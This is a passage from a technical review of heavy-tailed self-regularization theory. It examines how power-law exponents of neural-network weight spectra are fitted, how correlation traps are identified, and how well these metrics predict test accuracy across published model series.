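An eigenvalue of the shuffled matrix counts as a correlation trap if it lies clearly above the Marchenko–Pastur edge. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, use the criterion

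$$\lambda_{\text{trap}} > \lambda^{+} + \Delta_{TW},$$

where λ⁺ is the edge of the fitted Marchenko–Pastur law. The margin Δ comes from the Tracy–Widom law, which describes how far the largest eigenvalue of a noise matrix typically strays from the edge.

The test shuffles the entries without replacement, computes the eigenvalues, fits the Marchenko–Pastur law at the layer's own Q, and counts the eigenvalues beyond the margin. WeightWatcher, which does the fitting, first rescales the spectrum and checks for outliers only if the fitted noise scale is below one, since outliers leave less variance for the bulk. Prakash and Martin repeat the shuffle 50 times per layer because a trap that appears in only one shuffle could be due to chance.

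For a square matrix with 1,000 eigenvalues and unit variance, the edge is 4 and the typical fluctuation is about 0.025, so an eigenvalue of 4.5 would clearly be a trap. With 200 eigenvalues, the fluctuation is about 0.07.

Only a property of the entries themselves can survive the shuffle, such as a huge weight or a nonzero average. In a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a single entry has to be about 32 standard deviations from zero to produce an outlier by itself. A nonzero average is much easier to overlook. If it exceeds about 3% of the entries' standard deviation, the same matrix has an outlier even though no individual weight is unusual. Subtracting the average before the shuffle removes this outlier, and Prakash and Martin include centring among their controls.

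Martin describes traps as isolated rank-one perturbations (matrices with a single nonzero singular value) that distort the spectrum. But shuffling the weight matrix's entries destroys a rank-one pattern that is spread evenly over the matrix, provided the pattern's entries average to zero. The shuffle test therefore misses many large learned directions, which is desirable if one wants to find only unusual entries.

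A poor overall fit to the Marchenko–Pastur law cannot replace the edge criterion for identifying traps. In one 200-eigenvalue layer of an overtrained digit classifier, Prakash and Martin found nine traps and a distance D of 0.304. Nine eigenvalues can shift the cumulative distribution by at most 0.045, so most of that distance must come from the bulk. Conversely, a single trap in an otherwise perfect spectrum would barely change D.

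In their 2025 paper, Prakash and Martin used standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-values for this comparison as evidence of traps. In their 2026 paper, they state that these p-values are not calibrated, because the eigenvalues depend on one another and the noise scale comes from the same data. They therefore simulate whole noise matrices and use the resulting distances as the reference.

A trap isn't necessarily harmful. Some have been found to have no noticeable effect, some to support useful predictions, and some to occur alongside overfitting. The shuffle shows that a layer has unusual entries, but finding out what they do requires running the model.

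### What one large eigenvalue does to the fit

An outlier can change alpha even if the rest of the tail stays the same. Take a tail with an alpha of exactly 3, keep the cutoff fixed and add one eigenvalue:

| Tail eigenvalues before | Alpha with one added at 10 times the cutoff | Alpha with one added at 1,000 times the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.71 | 2.24 |
| 100 | 2.93 | 2.77 |
| 1,000 | 2.99 | 2.97 |

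With 20 eigenvalues, the sum of the log ratios is 10, and an eigenvalue at 1,000 times the cutoff adds 6.9, or 69% of that sum. With 1,000 eigenvalues, the sum is 500, and the same outlier adds only about 1.4%.

If an outlier also makes the search choose a different cutoff, alpha can rise instead of falling. WeightWatcher's correction for "fingers" is meant for layers where this happens. The direction of the error therefore depends on the estimator, and one has to refit without the outlier to find it.

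Very small alphas can be hard to interpret. Prakash and Martin found alphas below 2 in networks that had also developed traps. These low values could reflect a heavier tail throughout the layer, a few outliers, or both. Refitting without the outliers would help distinguish these causes.

### Fused attention matrices

An attention layer uses three matrices, called query, key and value, to decide which words to relate and what to pass on. Some models store them as one fused matrix. For three square matrices of the same width, the fused correlation matrix is, up to normalisation,

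$$W^T W = W_Q^T W_Q + W_K^T W_K + W_V^T W_V.$$

When the query, key and value matrices are combined into one, their contributions in each direction add together, so the eigenvalues of the combined matrix are not a pooled list of the three separate spectra. One matrix with large weights can dominate the combined spectrum and hide a modest tail in another.

Fusing also changes the shape. Three square matrices become one with Q = 3, which raises the noise baseline with a median cutoff from 2.1 to between 3.0 and 3.5. Alphas therefore differ between models with fused and separate storage even before training.

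Ding provides indirect evidence for analyzing the query, key and value matrices separately. Ding fitted a two-parameter curve to the sizes of individual weights in 12 language models. In separately stored query and key matrices, the shape parameter had moved from its initial value by a median of 0.070, compared with 0.014 in the other matrices, including the value matrix. Ding therefore treats fused matrices as a mixed case. The result concerns individual weights, not eigenvalues, but it suggests that training affects the parts of a fused matrix differently.

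The remedy is to split the matrix before the fit. The model's code is worth checking for where to cut, because some implementations interleave the three parts head by head.

### Embeddings and layers with few eigenvalues

Embedding matrices are tall, with one row for each word or word fragment. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a width of 768, Q is about 65. Pure noise with unit variance then has eigenvalues only between 0.77 and 1.26, and the median rule gives an alpha of about 11. Rows for common words also receive many more updates than rows for rare ones, so the Marchenko–Pastur assumption of a single noise variance for the whole matrix is doubtful. Few studies, if any, have calibrated alpha for embeddings, so it seems safer to report their alphas separately and leave them out of a model's average.

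Small layers have the opposite problem, too few data points. The final layer of a ten-category classifier has at most ten nonzero eigenvalues, and Martin and Mahoney left out such a layer when analyzing LeNet5 for this reason. An attention head of width 64 has at most 64, and a LoRA adapter has only as many as its rank, often 8 or 16. Even in the ResNet18 layer, with 100 eigenvalues, only 50 lie above a median cutoff, which gives a standard error of 0.28 at an alpha of 3.

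Overlapping windows don't fully solve this. They produce more eigenvalues, but the windows share many weights, so the eigenvalues contain less independent information than their number suggests.

A large matrix can also have fewer useful eigenvalues than its dimensions imply. Martin and Mahoney found that the smallest singular value was close to zero in 6 of 24 ImageNet layers. Near-zero eigenvalues don't affect a fit with a high cutoff, but when k is half the number of eigenvalues, the cutoff is the median, and they lower it.

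### Checks before trusting an alpha

- Record the estimator, the cutoff and the number of eigenvalues above it. Be wary of fits with fewer than about 50.
- Vary the cutoff. If alpha keeps changing, a single exponent doesn't describe the tail.
- Calculate a p-value from synthetic fits and compare the power law with truncated and log-normal alternatives.
- Shuffle the entries several times and refit, both for a noise baseline and to find correlation traps.
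- Remove the largest one or two eigenvalues and refit.
- Compare layers of the same shape, or use windows of a fixed shape.
- Split fused attention matrices, and keep embeddings and very small layers out of the average.

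## What the exponent is believed to say about training

A well-fitted alpha describes the shape of a layer's spectrum. According to HT-SR, training moves the layer's weights away from independent noise and builds up correlations among them, and a smaller alpha means that these correlations are stronger and extend over more scales.

### Regularisation without a penalty

Regularisation usually means adding a penalty to the error that training tries to reduce. If L is the error on the training data, one minimises

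$$L + c\sum_{l}\lVert W_l\rVert,$$

where the double bars measure the size of each layer's weights and the constant c sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty favours small weights, which makes it harder for the network to fit every quirk of its examples. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is another deliberate restraint of this kind.

Martin and Mahoney claim that ordinary training restrains a network in a similar way without any penalty. Part of their evidence is the stable rank, which is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one. In their 512 by 512 layer, training more than doubled the largest eigenvalue but left the sum almost unchanged, so the stable rank fell from roughly 128 to 57. The weights stayed about the same size overall, but more of their squared size lay in a few directions. In a small version of AlexNet trained without explicit regularisers,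 the stable rank fell as accuracy rose, and both levelled off at the same time.

Adding dropout or a weight penalty to the small AlexNet lowered the stable rank further, and dropout also pushed the largest eigenvalues much higher. This is probably the best reason to call the spectral change a form of regularisation, since known regularisers move the spectrum in the same direction. The result doesn't show that the spectral change itself helps the network.

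### Observation, model and inference

HT-SR combines an observation, a model and an inference, and one can accept the observation without the other two.

The spectra of trained layers in large networks have long upper tails, an observation that critics of the theory mostly accept. Mason-Williams and colleagues reject alpha as a measure of quality, but write that their results lend support to the idea that stochastic gradient descent (the standard training method, which updates the weights after each small batch of examples) makes spectra heavier-tailed.

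Martin and Mahoney model weight matrices by analogy with random matrices that have heavy-tailed entries, because physicists have found that such matrices reproduce the large-scale statistics of strongly correlated systems. The analogy may also be partly literal. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020), by Mahoney and a co-author, shows that individual weights can develop heavy-tailed distributions during training, and suggests that real spectra may reflect both this and correlations between weights.

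The inference is that a network with heavier-tailed layers generalises better, meaning it does better on data it has not seen. This doesn't follow from the observation or the model, because a layer's strong correlations could reflect only the peculiarities of its training set. Testing the inference requires comparing alpha with test accuracy, and such comparisons have given mixed results.

Some indirect support comes from outside the original group. Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, trained networks of different sizes on images and tabular data, then ran membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a record was in the training set. The attacks succeeded more often on networks with a higher stable rank. This fits the idea that networks with less self-regularisation memorise more, but the result is a correlation and concerns stable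 rank, not alpha.

### The 5+1 phases

Martin and Mahoney sort spectra into five main phases and one degenerate case:

| Phase | Spectrum | Model of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random-like | Marchenko–Pastur, with the largest eigenvalue at the edge | Noise, with little or no signal |
| Bleeding-out | Marchenko–Pastur, plus a small shelf of eigenvalues just above the edge | Noise plus a medium-sized signal |
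| Bulk plus spikes | Marchenko–Pastur bulk, with one or more eigenvalues well above it | Noise plus a larger signal in a few directions |
| Bulk-decay | Poorly fitting bulk, with many eigenvalues spread out above it | Noise plus a complex signal that the spikes don't fully capture |
| Heavy-tailed | No usable edge; the largest eigenvalue lies far beyond any plausible bulk | Little noise and a strong, correlated signal |
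| Rank collapse | Many eigenvalues at zero | Too much regularisation, with many directions lost |

Random matrix theory gives an exact threshold for the step from random-like to bleeding-out. Take noise of unit variance and add a single pattern, a rank-one matrix of size |Δ|. An eigenvalue leaves the bulk only if |Δ| is larger than (NM)^(1/4), and it then sits at

$$\lambda_{\max} = \left(\frac{1}{Q} + \frac{|\Delta|^2}{N}\right)\left(1 + \frac{N}{|\Delta|^2}\right).$$

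For a 512 by 512 matrix, the threshold is 22.6, and a pattern of that size makes up only about 0.2% of the matrix's total squared size. A pattern twice that size produces an eigenvalue of 6.25, clearly above the edge at 4. Patterns below the threshold leave no visible outlier. A random-like layer may therefore have learned something, and Martin and Mahoney find such layers in small networks with fairly good test accuracy.

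Bleeding-out and bulk-decay can look alike, since both have extra eigenvalues above the bulk edge. Martin and Mahoney tell them apart by the shape of the histogram there, which is concave in bleeding-out and convex in bulk-decay. They also use the soft rank, which is the bulk edge divided by the largest eigenvalue. It is 1 for pure noise and about 0.14 for the LeNet5 layer, and they set it to 0 when no bulk fits.

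In smaller, older networks whose spectra have a bulk and spikes, the edge of the bulk separates signal from noise. Martin and Mahoney compare this with Tikhonov regularisation, a classical method that damps directions in the data below a size the user chooses. In the heavy-tailed phase no such size exists, because the eigenvalues run continuously from small to very large, which is what they mean by correlations at every scale.

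Not every layer goes through all the phases. In one run of the small AlexNet, the larger dense layer went from random-like to bulk plus spikes within a few epochs and then stayed there, while its largest eigenvalue rose slowly from about 3 to about 4.

Martin and Mahoney assign phases mainly by looking at histograms, and alpha matters only once a heavy tail has formed. Some recent summaries give alpha a larger role. Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, lists random, bulk plus spikes, three heavy-tailed phases with boundaries at alphas of 6 and 2, and rank collapse. This list omits Martin and Mahoney's bleeding-out and bulk-decay phases, and alpha defines three of its six phases. But alpha can also be fitted to a bulk with a dozen spikes, so alpha alone can't determine the phase.

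### Three classes of heavy tail

The three heavy-tailed phases in Hadfield's list correspond to three classes of random matrix, which Martin and Mahoney define by mu, the tail exponent of the matrix entries.

A rough count explains where the classes begin and end. An entry produces an outlying eigenvalue when its square exceeds about N. If the matrix is about as tall as it is wide, it has about M² entries, and the chance that any one of them is this large falls as M to the power −mu/2. The expected number of outliers therefore scales as

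$$M^{\,2-\mu/2}.$$

At mu = 2 the number of outliers is proportional to M, so they make up a fixed share of the spectrum at any matrix size. Between 2 and 4 the number grows more slowly than M. Above 4 it shrinks towards zero as M grows. With M = 1,000, and ignoring constant factors, the formula gives about 32 outliers for mu = 3 and 0.03 for mu = 5.

The relation alpha = 1 + mu/2 turns these boundaries into values of alpha:

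| Class | mu | Alpha in the infinite limit | Very large matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very heavy-tailed | 0 to 2 | 1 to 2 | Power law with no bulk edge |
| Moderately heavy-tailed, or fat-tailed | 2 to 4 | 2 to 3 | Power-law tail that holds a shrinking share of the eigenvalues |
| Weakly heavy-tailed | Above 4 | None | Marchenko–Pastur |

According to Martin and Mahoney's 2019 summary, nearly all layers of the large image classifiers they examined appear to belong to the moderate class. These layers should therefore have alphas between 2 and 3 under the formula. Published ranges for healthy layers extend to 4 or even 6, for different reasons.

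The upper limit of 4 is roughly the theoretical boundary of 3 plus an allowance for finite size. For mu between 2 and 4, fitted alphas in realistic matrices follow a different line from the theoretical one, a × mu + b, whose coefficients one has to estimate by simulation. The fitted values can be well above the theoretical ones, as in AlexNet's final layer. Martin and Mahoney therefore use a rule of thumb that fitted alphas between 2 and 4 belong to the moderate class, but they warn that the upper part of the range is less certain.

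The threshold of 6 seems to come from experience. Nearly all the layers in the 2018 study had alphas below 6, and a finite matrix with mu above 4 can still show a short power-law tail. Random-matrix theory has no boundary at an alpha of 6. By the formula, that alpha would imply a mu of 10, far into the range where the theory predicts no power law in a large matrix.

### Changing only the batch size

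Martin and Mahoney's main experiment on the phases used the small AlexNet, which has two convolutional layers, dense layers of 4096 by 384 and 384 by 192, and a final layer for ten classes. They trained it on CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour images with 50,000 training examples. They varied only the batch size, the number of images the network processes before each weight update, using nine sizes from 500 down to 2. They trained at a learning rate of 0.01 for at most 100 epochs and plotted the combined eigenvalues of ten runs for each batch size.

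The larger dense layer went through all five main phases:

| Batch size | Phase | Updates per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 500 and 250 | Random-like | 100 and 200 |
| 100 | Bleeding-out | 500 |
| 32 | Bulk plus spikes | About 1,560 |
| Below 32 | Spikes grow and spread, leading to bulk-decay | 3,125 at a batch size of 16 |
| 2 | Heavy-tailed | 25,000 |

The smaller dense layer showed four of the five. Rank collapse did not occur in this experiment, but Martin and Mahoney produced it separately with an extreme weight penalty.

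The accuracies appear only as curves, without numerical values. Test accuracy was highest at very small batch sizes and declined gradually as batch size increased. Training accuracy was roughly flat up to a batch size of about 100 and then fell as well. The networks trained with the largest batches therefore fit even their training data less well than the others did.

A simpler explanation is that layers trained with large batches may look random because they have barely moved from their initial values. At a fixed learning rate, a network with a batch size of 500 makes 250 times fewer updates per epoch than one with a batch size of 2. Martin and Mahoney repeated the runs for ten times as long and report substantially the same results. Ten times as many epochs would give the network with a batch size of 500 as many updates as one with a batch size of 50 had originally. If only the number of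 updates mattered, we would expect outliers by then. The rerun is therefore some evidence against the simpler explanation, but it is weak because they don't give the spectra or the actual stopping times.

Martin and Mahoney interpret the result to mean that small batches let training "squeeze out" finer correlations from the data, while large batches average them away. They wanted to explain the generalisation gap, the tendency of networks trained with large batches to do worse on new data. In 2018, they wrote that the experiment "provides an explanation" for the gap. In the 2021 journal version, they wrote only that it suggested one, and added that they were not aiming for strong causal claims. They also cite a 2018 study by Shallue and colleagues, which found that, given enough computing power, large batches do not in themselves harm performance on new data.

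The experiment shows that changing one training setting, the batch size, can move a layer from a Marchenko–Pastur spectrum to one that looks heavy-tailed. It is weaker evidence about alpha, because Martin and Mahoney tracked the change with the stable rank, the soft rank and the shape of the histogram, not with fitted exponents. Batch size may not be special, since they expected that varying the learning rate would have had the same effect.

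### From "smaller is better" to an optimum near 2

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers took a heavier tail, meaning a smaller alpha, to indicate more self-regularisation and therefore a better network. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* summarises the theory as a negative correlation between the tail exponent and generalisation performance. At the heavy-tailed end, the only phase considered bad was rank collapse, which Martin and Mahoney defined by eigenvalues at zero, not by a small alpha.

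By 2025 the theory had a lower limit for alpha. *SETOL* puts ideal learning at an alpha of 2, where the HT-SR condition coincides with a separate condition from SETOL's own theory, and warns that a layer below 2 may be slightly overfit, meaning too closely adapted to its training examples. In the same year, Prakash and Martin described an alpha below 2 as a sign that a layer is "potentially" overfitting. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) drops that qualifier and calls 2 a hard cutoff. In November 2026, Martin called an alpha near 2 the practical optimum and layers below it "overcorrelated".

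Almost every ImageNet layer in the 2018 study had an alpha above 2, so the early data could hardly have shown that smaller alphas stop being better below 2. Above 2, "smaller is better" and "closer to 2 is better" make nearly the same predictions. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* still uses both descriptions, treating smaller alphas as better and 2 as the optimum.

If a heavier tail reflects more regularisation, a layer with a very heavy tail should be too restrained, which is how Martin and Mahoney describe rank collapse. Overfitting is the opposite fault, so this account does not easily explain why a very heavy tail would also indicate overfitting. Martin's word "overcorrelated" suggests a possible explanation, since a layer can pick up correlations that exist only in its training examples. But alpha then measures how strong the correlations are, not how much training has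 restrained the network, and one needs other evidence to tell whether the correlations are useful. Preen and Smith associate alphas below 2 with both overfitting and rank collapse, without discussing how the two conflict.

### The bands in recent papers

Most recent papers use this reading to define a range of healthy alpha values, but some only compare a network's layers with one another. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) estimates alpha with the Hill estimator and treats a layer as overtrained if its alpha is low relative to the other layers, and as undertrained if it is very high. By this standard, the early layers are overtrained in LLaDA-8B, a language model that generates text by gradually filling in masked words. Alpha varies much less across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a conventional language model.

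| Source | Too high | Healthy | Too low | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prakash and Martin, 2025 | Above 5 or 6 | 2 to 5 or 6 | Below 2 | Own training runs for the lower limit; mainly convention for the upper |
| *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* | Above 5 or 6 | 2 to 5 or 6 | Below 2 | The same |
| Martin, 2026 | No limit given | Near 2 | Below 2 | Fits to hundreds of trained models |
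| Hadfield | Above 6 | 2 to 6, ideally 2 | 1 to 2 | Convention |
| Mason-Williams and colleagues | Above 6 | 2 to 6 | Below 2 | Convention, which they test and reject |
| Preen and Smith | Above 4 | 2 to 4 | Below 2 | Convention |
| *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* | High for the network | Even across layers | Low for the network | Convention from layer-wise training methods |

The evidence for the lower limit is more direct than the evidence for the upper one. In the grokking experiments (grokking is a sudden improvement on new data long after a network has memorised its training examples), alpha fell below 2 around the time test accuracy collapsed, but the networks were small, and Martin co-wrote the 2025 study. Fits to released models show the range where alpha tends to lie in trained layers, but without a comparison with poorly trained models, they can't establish that values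 outside that range are bad.

The upper limit is looser, and the sources disagree about what lies above it. Preen and Smith take an alpha above 4 to indicate an undertrained, near-random layer. Hadfield lists a layer with an alpha above 6 as one that has already developed a power-law tail but needs more training.

Whether the upper limit for alpha is set at 4 or 6 changes the diagnosis of ordinary networks. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 100 networks with five hidden layers of 512 units to recognise handwritten digits. The average alphas of the six weight matrices ranged from 3.79 to 4.82. With a limit of 6, all six matrices count as healthy, but with a limit of 4, five of them count as near-random, even though the networks classified 96.8% of test digits correctly. "Near-random" is clearly the wrong description, although more training might have lowered the alphas.

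An alpha in the wider band, between 2 and 6, does not prove that a layer has been trained. Mason-Williams and colleagues generated 10,000 untrained 512 by 512 layers, and a small but non-negligible share had alphas in that range.

Mason-Williams and colleagues also gave networks initial weights with different spectra. Networks that started with an average alpha above 6 still learned the task, and their alphas fell towards the band between 2 and 6 as they learned. But the final alpha correlated with the initial one, and some networks that performed well finished outside the band. They conclude that trained networks usually land in the band partly because of how initial weights are normally chosen. These experiments used one small architecture and an easy task, so initialisation may have a weaker effect after the much longer training of a large model. The results still show that an unusual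 initialisation can make the standard bands misleading.

### Heavy tails without gradient noise

Each small batch gives a slightly different estimate of the direction the weights should move. Many accounts of heavy-tailed spectra rely on this variation, called gradient noise, including Martin and Mahoney's explanation of the batch-size results. If they are right that large batches average away the fine structure, training on the whole data set at every step should be the least likely way to produce a heavy tail.

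In *Crafting Heavy-Tails in Weight Matrix Spectrum without Gradient Noise*, Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested whether heavy-tailed spectra require gradient noise. They trained two-layer networks using the full data set for every update, so there was no gradient noise. Heavy tails still appeared after several steps if the steps were large enough, both with plain gradient descent and with Adam, a common variant that adapts the step size for each weight. In their account, a large step first creates a spike in the spectrum that carries information about the task, and further steps mix the spike with the bulk until the spectrum has a continuous tail.

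This rules out gradient noise as a necessary cause. Noise may still have produced the tails in the batch-size experiment, since Martin and Mahoney used a fixed learning rate and never tried full batches with large steps. The result is also consistent with a link between heavy tails and generalisation. According to the published version, *From Spikes to Heavy Tails* (2025), the learning rates that shape the spectrum early in training can also help the two-layer network generalise. Kothapalli and colleagues add that their setting is much simpler than a large network.

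Networks can have heavy tails and still generalise poorly, which is a more serious difficulty. In Mason-Williams and colleagues' experiments, networks with an initial alpha between 1 and 3 failed to generalise and kept roughly the same alpha throughout training. Those between 2 and 3 were in the healthy band the whole time. A defender of HT-SR could reasonably object that these spectra were imposed at initialisation, whereas the theory concerns tails that training creates. But someone who has only the finished weights can't tell where the tail came from.

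Proponents of HT-SR say the theory doesn't depend on any single mechanism for producing heavy tails. Martin and Mahoney call it an operational theory, built from observations of real networks and meant to guide practice. Hodgkinson and colleagues, including Mahoney, later proposed a random-matrix model in which three independent factors contribute to power-law tails: complex correlations in the data, a lower "temperature" during training (roughly, less randomness in where the weights settle) and less disorder in the eigenvectors. Under this model, noise-free training can produce heavy tails.

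This answers Kothapalli and colleagues' objection, but it makes alpha harder to interpret. If the data and the training procedure can each produce a heavy tail, two layers can have the same alpha for different reasons. A change in alpha is easiest to interpret when the data, architecture and initialisation stay the same, as they did in the batch-size experiment. A difference between two released models whose training histories are unknown is much harder to interpret.

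## How well the exponent predicts model quality

Each alpha describes one layer, so comparing alpha with a model's test score requires combining the alphas of dozens or hundreds of layers into one number. The best-known results in favour of HT-SR use a number that also includes the size of the weights, so they are weaker evidence about alpha itself than they may seem.

### Three scores for a whole model

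Average alpha is the plain mean over a model's L layers:

$$\bar\alpha = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\alpha_l.$$

Weighted alpha also includes the logarithm of each layer's largest eigenvalue:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\alpha_l\,\log_{10}\lambda_{\max,l}.$$

The alpha-norm of a layer is the sum of its eigenvalues, each raised to the power alpha. A model's score is the average of the logarithms:

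$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log_{10}\sum_{i}\lambda_{i,l}^{\alpha_l}.$$

If the largest eigenvalue dominates the sum in the alpha-norm, the logarithm of the alpha-norm is close to weighted alpha, which is alpha times the logarithm of that eigenvalue. The two metrics therefore usually agree. For the toy layer, with an alpha of 2.32 and a largest eigenvalue of 12, the base-10 logarithm of the alpha-norm is 2.79 and weighted alpha is 2.50.

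HT-SR predicts that better models have lower values of all three metrics. This prediction is less intuitive for weighted alpha, because a heavier tail lowers alpha but raises the largest eigenvalue. In a power-law tail with 100 eigenvalues, the largest is typically about 10 times the cutoff at an alpha of 3 and 100 times the cutoff at an alpha of 2. If the cutoff is 1, the layer contributes 3 × log₁₀(10) = 3 at an alpha of 3 and 2 × log₁₀(100) = 4 at an alpha of 2, so it scores worse at the supposed optimum of 2. At a cutoff of 10, both contributions are 6, and the heavier tail scores better only at cutoffs above 10.

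### The 2021 meta-analysis

In the study they published in *Nature Communications* in 2021, Martin and colleagues compared such scores with test accuracies that other people had reported for pretrained models. They trained nothing themselves and used no data. They began with four series of ImageNet classifiers. The models in a series share a basic design and differ mainly in depth. For each series, they fitted a straight line and reported R², the share of the variation in test error that the line accounts for:

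| Series | Models | Total squared size of the weights (log) | Largest eigenvalue (log) | Weighted alpha | Alpha-norm (log) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Weighted alpha correlated best with accuracy on the ResNets, including the 19 models of the ResNet-1K series, the only sizeable sample here. On VGG and DenseNet, the largest eigenvalue alone correlated better. A high R² is easy to get with four to six models, since a fitted line has two adjustable parameters and almost anything that changes steadily with depth will correlate with accuracy.

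The table has no column for average alpha. Martin and colleagues write that average alpha does less well at predicting trends within a series of good models, for instance as depth changes. They recommend it for telling badly trained models from well-trained ones.

Their supplement extends the comparison to 211 image classifiers in 27 series, each with one architecture and one data set. The fit ranges from excellent to useless. The average R² across the series is 0.68 for both weighted alpha and the alpha-norm, 0.66 for the total squared size of the weights and 0.59 for the largest eigenvalue. (The paper's summary table lists averages of about 3.9, which must be an error because R² can't exceed 1.) Weighted alpha beat total size in 17 of the 27 series, but its average R² is only about 0.02 higher, so the exponent adds very little on average.

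Weighted alpha predicted model quality poorly in some tests. With 12 VGG models instead of 6, its R² was 0.27, compared with 0.75 for the largest eigenvalue. For six ResNets trained to recognise bird species, its R² was 0.08, compared with 0.95. Both measures of size put all six ResNets in the correct order, while weighted alpha ranked more pairs incorrectly than correctly.

Martin and colleagues also left out some models after looking at the results. They removed two EfficientNets as outliers and dropped the entire series of ResNeXt models trained on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 categories) because it showed no trend with the size metrics. Their summary table includes only series with at least five models and a positive correlation with test error, according to its caption. Selecting series by their correlation inflates the average correlation. The detailed tables are a better guide because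 they include series that don't meet these criteria, such as the bird classifiers.

### GPT and GPT-2

The same study compares OpenAI's first GPT model with GPT-2 small, which has the same architecture and number of layers but learned from more and better text. GPT-2 small is clearly the better model. Three larger versions of GPT-2 complete the comparison:

| Model | Largest eigenvalue (log) | Weighted alpha |
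|---|---|---|
| GPT | 1.72 | 7.01 |
| GPT-2 small | 2.54 | 9.62 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.58 | 9.74 |
| GPT-2 large | 1.99 | 7.67 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.92 | 7.17 |

A lower weighted alpha is supposed to indicate a better model, but the weakest of the five models has the lowest value. Martin and colleagues attribute this to many layers in GPT whose largest eigenvalues are unusually small, which they call scale collapse. A small largest eigenvalue can hide a bad exponent in the weighted average. For example, a layer with an alpha of 8 and a largest eigenvalue of 3 contributes only 3.8, while one with an alpha of 3.5 and a largest eigenvalue of 100 contributes 7.

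Plain alpha correctly ranks GPT-2 small as better than GPT. In GPT, one group of layers has alphas around 4, and another has alphas that rise with depth to as much as 12. In GPT-2 small, the corresponding groups are around 3.5 and below about 6. This is one of the better results for alpha as a diagnostic, since the architecture is the same and the difference is large. But it comes from a single pair of models, and Martin and colleagues knew which one was better when they decided which score to trust.

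Plain alpha is much less useful for ranking good models. Its averages for GPT-2 medium, large and XL are 3.82, 3.97 and 3.81. The paper reporting these averages describes them as decreasing with model size, but they rise and then fall, and the larger models also have more layers with unusually high alphas.

Another of their examples shows how flexible the interpretation can be. Compressing a small ResNet lowered its accuracy from 91.45% to 91.02%. The original had the lower average alpha, which they count as a success for the theory. But it also had two layers with alphas far above 6 that the compressed model lacked, and they take this as a sign that compression improved those layers. Without the accuracy figures, a reader would not know which observation to follow.

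### A contest and a Simpson's paradox

The models in these series differ in depth and training at the same time. To separate the two, Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, analysed 150 image classifiers that the organisers of a 2020 contest had trained to test methods of predicting generalisation. The networks fall into ten groups. Within each group the depth is fixed, while training settings such as batch size, dropout and weight decay vary. (In some groups the width of certain layers varies too.)

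Scale metrics measure how large the weights are, while shape metrics, such as alpha, describe how the eigenvalues are distributed. Within each group of networks, alpha fell as test accuracy rose, as HT-SR predicts. But across all 54 networks trained on photographs of house numbers, alpha rose with accuracy. A trend that reverses when groups are combined is called a Simpson's paradox.

Here is an invented example with two depths and three training settings. For simplicity, every layer in a network has the same alpha and the same largest eigenvalue, so weighted alpha is just a product:

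| Network | Alpha | Largest eigenvalue (log) | Weighted alpha | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, setting A | 2.8 | 1.4 | 3.92 | 84% |
| Shallow, setting B | 3.0 | 1.3 | 3.90 | 82% |
| Shallow, setting C | 3.2 | 1.2 | 3.84 | 80% |
| Deep, setting A | 3.8 | 0.9 | 3.42 | 94% |
| Deep, setting B | 4.0 | 0.8 | 3.20 | 92% |
| Deep, setting C | 4.2 | 0.7 | 2.94 | 90% |

At either depth, accuracy is 10 points lower for each unit increase in alpha. Across all six networks, however, a fitted line rises by about 8 points per unit of alpha, with an R² of 0.65. The trend reverses because the deep networks have both higher alphas and higher accuracy. Accuracy increases with the largest eigenvalue at each depth, but decreases with it across all six networks.

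Weighted alpha gets the comparison between depths right in this example, since all the deep networks score lower than all the shallow ones. But at each depth it now ranks the least accurate network best. Weighted alpha follows whichever of its two factors changes by the larger percentage, here the logarithm of the eigenvalue.

Martin and Mahoney found something similar in the real data. They argue that weighted alpha works well because it combines scale and shape and so removes the paradox, which it did for the pooled house-number networks. Their tables of results within groups are less encouraging. The next table averages them over the groups in each task. Kendall's tau compares the order of every pair of models and runs from −1 to 1. Since a lower score should mean higher accuracy, tau should be negative:

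| Score | R², small colour images | Tau, small colour images | R², house numbers | Tau, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alpha | 0.55 | −0.41 | 0.58 | −0.63 |
| Largest eigenvalue (log) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Weighted alpha | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.47 | −0.53 |
| D, the distance of the power-law fit | 0.24 | −0.22 | 0.71 | −0.66 |

Average alpha is the only score that does reasonably well on both tasks. Its tau has the expected sign in every group, but the strength of the relationship varies widely, with R² from 0.09 to 0.88. Weighted alpha is nearly useless within the groups trained on small colour images, and in one of them it ranks the networks largely in the wrong order (tau = 0.70). On the house numbers, D, which measures how closely a tail follows a power law, predicts accuracy slightly better than alpha does, so the closeness of the fit may matter as much as the tail's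 steepness.

Why scale and shape metrics disagree is easiest to understand within a group of models. Better training settings produce stronger correlations, which lengthen the tail, so alpha falls and the largest eigenvalue grows. Classical learning theory bounds a network's error by the size of its weights, which suggests that this growth should lead to higher error. Martin and Mahoney offer only a tentative, untested explanation for why scale metrics work better when depth changes.

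These networks are also an unusual sample, because in many of the colour-image groups test accuracy falls as training accuracy approaches 100%. Martin and Mahoney take this as a sign of overtraining. They excluded layers with an alpha of 8 or more from the averages, so a network's average could improve if one of its layers became bad enough to be excluded.

### Hundreds of translation models

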